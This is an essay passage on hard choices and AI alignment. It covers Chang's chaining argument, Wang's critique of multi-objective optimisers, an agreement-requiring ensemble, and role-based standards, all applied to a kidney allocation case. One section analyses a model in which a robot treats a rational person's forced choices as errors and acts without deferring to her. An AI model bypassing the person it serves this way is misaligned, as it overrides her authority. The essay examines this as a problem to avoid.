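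Whether A and B are incomparable or on a par affects whether anyone can justify choosing between them. Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, holds that a justified choice depends on some comparison between the options. Ines would have such a comparison if A and B were on a par, but not if they were incomparable.

Chang's Chaining Argument is meant to show that options in hard cases are comparable. A kidney version starts with a patient who has no dependants, joined the list yesterday, and has a clearly weaker claim than A. We then add waiting time, one day at a time, until this patient matches B. Chang assumes that a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. Every patient in the chain, including B, is therefore comparable with A.

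*Heaps and Chains* (Elson, 2014) objects that "comparable with" is vague. Similar reasoning would take us from the premise that removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. *Parity and Comparability* (2016) adds that the assumption about small changes may beg the question, because it leaves very little room for incomparability.

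Vagueness could also explain the result of the small-improvement test. Perhaps it is indeterminate whether A's claim is stronger than B's, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald, and one more month needn't settle this. Chang accepts that the test alone is consistent with vagueness but offers separate arguments against that reading.

Ines might also be uncertain which patient has the stronger claim, and the extra month doesn't tell her. But uncertainty explains why she can't choose only if she also lacks exact probabilities. If she had them, she could pick the patient whose claim was stronger on average, and if the averages were equal, an extra month would break the tie. If uncertainty is the problem, further thought may reveal the right answer, whereas if A and B are on a par, there may be no right answer to find.

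### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that current AI agents can't identify hard choices and couldn't resolve them even if they did. Wang calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good, so the term covers both parity and incomparability.

The argument concerns agents that pursue several objectives. One common method weights each objective and adds up the results. If a dependant is worth 1 point and a year of waiting is worth 1.5, A's dependants are worth 3 points in total, and so is B's extra wait. The two tie, and another month of waiting breaks the tie in B's favour. This pattern describes Marta. Other weights would give a different result, but every pair would still be either ranked or tied.

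Another method, Pareto optimisation, needs no weights. It discards an option if another dominates it, which means being at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and returns the rest. It returns both A and B, but it can also return several options when the choice is not hard. Wang points out that it would return both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, since each does better on one objective. It can also return options that someone finds exactly equal. A shopper may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, and Pareto optimisation returns both because neither bundle dominates the other.

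Wang's liver allocation example shows that an undominated set can still be useful. Researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies and compared them on deaths, regional fairness and transport distance, among other outcomes. They could rule out the dominated policies and leave the rest to policymakers, without treating those as equally good. A system can therefore leave a hard choice open without identifying it as hard.

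But the method would be poor at identifying hard choices. Patients in the largest kidney survey differed on up to eight features. If each feature were equally likely to favour either patient, one patient would be ahead on all eight in fewer than 1% of pairs. The system would flag almost every case, including many that most people find easy.

According to Wang, the failure to identify hard choices creates three alignment problems:

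- **Blockage.** If values have no exact exchange rate, developers can't give a system the correct weights. Ethics experts might all be certain that a choice is hard, and the system would still be unable to agree with them.
- **Untrustworthiness.** Sartre described a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. We would be suspicious of someone who found that choice easy, and we might distrust a system for the same reason.
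- **Unreliability.** Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by thinking it over. A system trained on the choice can't tell which.

Unreliability is the best supported of these, because many people in the kidney surveys who picked a patient when forced to choose flipped a coin when that was allowed. The argument about trust is weaker. Wang accepts that people have long relied on ordinary software that never treats a choice as hard. A language model can also output the words "this is a hard choice" without weighing anything, so apparent hesitation isn't a good reason to trust it.

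Wang doubts that better surveys would solve the reliability problem, because few respondents can distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. But respondents wouldn't need to know the concept to take the small-improvement test. They would only compare A with B, B+ with B and B+ with A, and researchers would interpret the answers. The test still wouldn't settle the dispute about vagueness and uncertainty.

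### An ensemble that has to agree

Wang's proposal builds on a suggestion by the philosophers Hájek and Rabinowicz that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to rank them either way. A system could contain several reward models with slightly different weights and prefer an option only if every model scores it higher. In this invented example, both models assign 1 point per dependant, so A's three dependants are worth 3 points in each, but they assign different values to a year of waiting.

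| B's extra wait | Model with 1.2 points a year | Model with 1.8 points a year | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 2.4, so A | 3.6, so B | Hard choice |
| 2 years and 1 month | 2.5, so A | 3.75, so B | Hard choice |
| 3 years | 3.6, so B | 5.4, so B | B |

An extra year might settle the choice for Ines, even if an extra month wouldn't. Wang presents the ensemble as a concept and hasn't tested whether it is feasible.

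The proposal weakens Wang's claim that systems designed as optimisers can't identify hard choices, because each model in the ensemble is an ordinary optimiser. It also shows that the undominated set lacked a limit on which weights are reasonable. An ensemble that allowed every possible weight would flag the same pairs as Pareto optimisation, while one that allowed only a single weight would never flag a choice as hard.

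Somebody therefore has to decide which weights are reasonable, which is itself a value judgment. In the example, the choice stops being hard as soon as B's extra wait exceeds two and a half years, a boundary as exact as the weights that Wang considers unjustified. When the models disagree, they could represent either several permissible views or several guesses about the one correct view. Wang intends the former, but the output would look the same in both cases.

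For Wang, resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer an option through deliberation, without learning new facts. If Sartre's student decides in this way to fight, he also changes who he is. A coin flip would select an option but leave him without a preference. Wang claims that no known AI system can revise its objectives as people do, because existing self-modifying systems still follow rules that people designed. The paper states this as fact without trying to prove it.

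It is unclear whether developers should want a system that can deliberate for itself when reasons conflict. Wang suggests that such a system might be easier to hold accountable for its choices, if AI systems can be accountable at all. But its objectives could move away from ours and become harder to interpret. A system that advises a surgeon may not need this ability, because the surgeon can deliberate.

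### Why forced choices can discourage deferring

Benavoli and colleagues argue formally that people should be able to say that neither option is better. In their model, a robot helps a person and has to learn her preferences. It can carry out its own proposal, do nothing, or defer to her, letting her accept or reject the proposal. Deferring is always optimal if the robot is uncertain what she wants and she never makes mistakes, but it is never optimal if the robot is certain what she wants and believes she sometimes makes mistakes.

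Forced choices can make a perfectly rational person look error-prone. In one of the paper's examples, a person judges options by two separate utilities:

| Option | Utility 1 | Utility 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 7.25 | 1.79 |
| Y | 9.10 | 8.88 |
| Z | 9.47 | 3.05 |

She always prefers Z to X, because Z is better on both utilities. Y and Z are incomparable for her, because each is better on one utility. The paper assumes that when she has to choose between them, she weighs the two utilities, with weights that vary a little from one occasion to the next. Suppose she gives utility 1 an average weight of 90%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. She picks Z only when that weight exceeds 94%, which happens about 21% of the time.

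A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat those choices as mistakes. With the average weights, Y is worth 9.08 and Z is worth 8.83. If the robot is certain of these figures, it expects 9.08 from carrying out Y and 9.03 from letting her decide, so it carries out Y without asking her.

If the robot instead represents both utilities and accepts that some options are incomparable, deferring to a rational person is never dominated. This is weaker than showing that deferring is best, because when Y and Z are incomparable, carrying out Y without asking isn't dominated either. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot in that case remains undecided and takes no action, but in a decision about a kidney, inaction also has consequences. Allowing incomplete preferences removes one reason for a system to bypass the person, but doesn't by itself give the system a reason to ask.

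### Responding to one kidney case

Some conflicts between objectives need no special treatment. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks like buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. They are more concerned about using one for choices such as whether to stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

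The kidney case is one of the harder choices. Suppose Ines is the surgeon on call, and a hospital system has to recommend A or B within a few hours. She chose A in an identical case last month, after a long discussion with colleagues, but chose B this morning, at the end of a night shift.

The system could ask Ines again. Wang reports that Chang wants machines to stop and wait for human input in hard choices. The best argument for asking is that Ines is responsible for the decision and can still make up her mind. But asking takes time, and she may be no closer to an answer. Wang notes that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to the driver would be useless and dangerous. When Benavoli and colleagues' model penalises communication, deferring is worthwhile only if the robot expects the person's answer to bring a gain that outweighs the penalty. If Ines's answer wouldn't reveal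 a better option, the reason to ask her is her authority, which that calculation leaves out.

Abstaining keeps the system from inventing a preference and presenting it as hers. But a kidney can't be stored for long, and if nobody steps in, the hospital will follow its default. If that default is to follow the waiting list, abstaining gives the kidney to B.

A coin flip would give both patients the same chance, and it is quick. Wang thinks arbitrary picking is fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona but often inappropriate for graver choices, and argues that it partly releases the agent from accountability. According to Wang, Chang thinks that picking arbitrarily between options on a par is never intrinsically permissible. These objections seem weaker if the hospital openly adopts a lottery because it is fair, since people can hold the hospital accountable for that policy. A more serious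 risk is that the system misclassifies the case. If Ines were really in Tom's position, a doctor's estimate of each patient's chances might settle the matter, and a coin flip could give the kidney to the wrong patient.

The system could also present the case for each patient without recommending either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant does this in a hard choice, helping the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. This respects Ines's judgment more than a recommendation would. But the presentation may sway her, especially if she is undecided, and no order of the arguments is neutral. Varying the order from case to case would prevent a consistent bias, but the order could still affect this decision.

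### Which of her answers should count

If the system has to act on Ines's own judgment, it needs to decide which one. The best reason to use this morning's answer is that she is entitled to change her mind. The obvious objection is that she was tired. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that serving people's current preferences may change those preferences in undesirable ways.

Ines may be more likely to stand by last month's answer because it came out of careful discussion. One partial solution, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is to follow the preferences a person would have if they were better informed or had thought longer. This works when someone's preferences change because they have learned something. If Ines's values have changed for another reason, one answer is not necessarily better informed than the other, and the system would be holding her to a view she no longer has if it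 followed last month's answer. More reflection may also leave her just as torn.

If the system averaged her answers over time, it would still have to decide how much weight to give her past, present and future views. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such averaging treats a person as a collection of moments.

The reason Ines changed her answer seems more important than which answer is more recent. If she chose B because she was exhausted, the system should prefer last month's answer. If she chose B because she had noticed a consideration that her colleagues missed, it should prefer this morning's. Asking her what changed her mind could help distinguish these cases, although she may not know. If nothing changed except which reason seemed stronger at the time, the system has no reason to treat one answer rather than the other as her real preference.

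### A standard for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role rather than individual preferences. They think the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. A hospital's allocation system would then apply an agreed policy, regardless of what Ines thought that morning. This is a strong advantage, because a patient's chance of getting a kidney shouldn't depend on which surgeon is on call or how well she slept. Patients could also read the policy and challenge it.

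Wang objects that such standards can also produce hard choices. A policy might require the system to respect long waits and to consider dependants, which is the conflict Ines faces. The hospital could avoid this by setting precise weights, but then it would have to choose between policies that are incommensurable, like the undominated policies for livers.

Moving the hard choice to the policy stage still lets people debate it in public, when no kidney is deteriorating, and then apply the policy consistently to many patients. But a precise policy will pick A or B even when neither has the stronger claim, and it may handle unforeseen cases badly. The hospital could let surgeons depart from the policy if they record their reasons, and use those records to find where the policy needs revision.

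A personal assistant has a different role. If Ines asked one whether to leave surgery to become an artist, it would have no agreed policy to apply. By Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' standard, it should help her understand both options and leave the decision to her.
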